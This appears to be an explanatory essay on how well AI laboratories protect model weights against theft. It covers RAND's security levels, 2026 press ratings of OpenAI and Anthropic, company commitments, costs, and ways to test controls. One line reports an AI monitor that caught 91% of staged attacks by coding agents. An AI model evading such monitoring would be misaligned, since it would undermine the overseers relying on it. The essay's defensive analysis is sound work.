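| SL1 | amateurs | one skilled person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | professionals looking for an easy target | one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | organised criminals, and insiders | ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | ordinary operations by leading state hacking services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
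| SL5 | the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 includes protection against insiders, so a laboratory at that level should stop an angry employee or a private thief like Ding from leaving with the weights. Stopping an employee backed by a foreign intelligence service would take at least SL4, and SL5 if his government considers the theft a top priority, because the service can tell him which alarms to avoid and supply him with tools he could not build himself.

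RAND wrote that SL5, the highest of its five security levels, was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. A shorter RAND guide in November 2024 kept the same levels, which cover only model weights and not research secrets.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how well both companies protect themselves, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what is needed against a capable state such as China.

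Press summaries made the companies sound slightly safer than this. Gupta wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the ratings suggest the companies can deter cybercriminals. That follows if they are at SL3, but if they are just below it, as Rosen believes, even a well-organised criminal group or an ordinary insider might succeed.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to". She also saw a mismatch between the dangers the companies describe and what they spend on security, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

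Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep cooperating on the problem. Faisal, writing for a small Pakistani technology site, adds that Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Gupta and Daily Sabah don't mention this objection. None of the three includes a reply from OpenAI, which did not immediately respond to Reuters.

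If RAND had no inside access, its ratings could be wrong in either direction. A company may have controls it has never announced, or may have announced controls that don't work. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 would then be unreliable. The broader conclusion, that a determined state could get through, is better supported because Anthropic agrees with it.

### What Anthropic's security does not cover

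Anthropic applies AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to its more capable models. When it introduced them in May 2025, Anthropic described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers. According to the February 2026 risk report, these measures do not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

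The term "sophisticated insiders" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. According to a footnote, it covers people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. An engineer with no training in espionage qualifies if his job includes running those systems. These are the people a foreign service would most want to recruit. Anthropic has controls that apply to them, such as the second approval, but it does not claim that the controls would stop them. In this respect, its standard seems less strict than SL3.

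Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still treats sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods as out of scope, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The review adds that Anthropic believes no leading developer, itself included, is secure against them. The risk report lists ten controls but withholds caveats about six of them, without identifying which six. Withholding the caveats makes sense if they describe weaknesses, but outsiders then cannot tell how much protection the controls provide.

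Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing power at new sites, some with weaker security than others, and attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences. Blocking distillation also gives rivals more reason to steal the weights, because they can no longer copy a model by training on its outputs.

A company gains little by admitting that a foreign state could steal from it, so the statement is good evidence about Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about competitors, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and looks better if their security is no better than its own.

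Laboratories rent much of their computing power, so cloud companies also hold the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post written under an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, argued that weights can be at most as secure as the cloud companies' machines. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams. According to the post, this had to include teams at the cloud companies themselves, and Anthropic probably could not stop them.

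The argument is sound as long as the cloud company's staff can read what is on the machines. A laboratory can make that harder by encrypting the weights with keys only it controls and by using processors that keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it. It still has to trust whoever makes and installs the processors. The author inferred a broken promise from the difficulty of keeping it and did not report a theft.

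### What other companies have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found commitments to secure model weights in 11 companies' policies. The policies differ widely in how much they commit each company to do. The versions below date from 2025, and companies revise them often.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is the easiest to check because it uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. But these are recommendations, and the company has noted that one developer's security does much less good if others with similar models do not match it.

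OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists kinds of security controls for models with what it calls High capability, including giving staff the least access their jobs require, hardware-backed sign-in, separate networks and regular outside audits. It does not name a RAND security level, so outsiders can ask whether OpenAI has a given control, but they can't tell from the framework which attackers the controls together are meant to stop.

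xAI made a short promise in August 2025, to have security good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its model. That is close to Anthropic's scope, with much less detail about how. Meta's framework of February 2025 would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team, and a critical-risk one to a small number of experts, with protection against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The last two words leave Meta free to decide that a safeguard costs too much. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, and nobody needs to steal those.

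None of the four companies promises to stop a top-priority operation by a major state. Under the security chapter of the EU code of practice, which all of them except Meta signed, companies are supposed to set a security goal that covers insider threats as well as non-state outsiders. That goes further than xAI's sentence, but each company still decides how capable an insider to plan for.

### What stronger security costs

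In early April 2026 Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. According to its August post, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. If each of the 150 engineers spent two months on this, it took 25 years of engineering time in total, in addition to delaying products.

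Anthropic did this to improve its security at a level it already considered achievable. It wrote in February 2026 that its ASL-3 standard had proved feasible to implement. The next steps would disrupt research more. Rosen said that protecting against a state such as China would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, and that this could slow model development.

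If approvals and extra sign-ins take 15 minutes a day from each of 1,000 researchers, the company loses the equivalent of 31 full-time researchers. Secrecy between teams can slow research in less visible ways. Two teams may run the same failed experiment, or nobody may connect a problem in one group with a solution in another. Irritated staff may also get around the controls, for example by discussing restricted work in a private chat.

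If only one laboratory limits access, it may fall behind the others. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require stronger security, since the requirement would apply to every American laboratory. It wouldn't apply to developers abroad, but they gain less from moving faster if they can no longer take the leading laboratory's results.

The government would also have to help. Rosen said the companies need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which few private firms can supply. This help would come with conditions. For example, staff would need clearance to see classified information, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get it. A company that depends on an agency for its security may also find it harder to refuse that agency's other requests. Government expertise does not guarantee success either, as the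 probable Chinese break-ins at US agencies show.

To limit expense, a company could keep a new flagship model on isolated machines and protect last year's model less strictly, since a thief would gain less from it. Research ideas are much harder to rank this way, because the company may not know which one matters until after people have discussed it freely.

### How to tell whether a control works

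To find out whether its controls work, a company needs someone to try to defeat them, because a list of controls shows only what has been installed. To test the limit on outgoing data, testers with an ordinary engineer's access could try to send a terabyte of meaningless data out of the machines that hold the weights. The company should record how much got out before anyone noticed, then repeat the test from a cloud provider's site and through any approved exceptions to the limit.

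Testing two-person approval takes fewer resources. Testers could submit poorly justified requests alongside real ones and count how many of these test requests colleagues approve. If colleagues rejected all of 30 test requests, the true approval rate could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a spy who could ask ten times without raising suspicion would have a good chance of succeeding, so the test should also check whether anyone reports repeated requests.

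Anthropic has published results of this kind for a different risk. Its February report says that an AI monitor watching its coding agents caught 91% of 187 staged attacks. The appendix on weight security lists ten controls but gives no test results for them. The company may have such results and prefer not to publish them, but an outside reviewer could confirm them without describing any weaknesses the tests found.

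The essay *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* examined 70 past breaches and concluded that hardware-backed sign-in, allowing only approved software and blocking outgoing traffic could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them. This is a reason to adopt all three controls. But the estimate is one person's judgement about what would have happened, and it covers only breaches that somebody discovered. Hackers who met these controls might also have tried something else. The estimate provides little evidence about employees with authorised access.

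A company can at least count how many people know each secret research method and check whether the number is falling. It can also give different teams slightly different versions of a harmless detail, such as a project's internal name. If one version turns up at a rival, investigators know which team to look at first. Finding none doesn't show that the method is safe, because a thief may have left out the detail.
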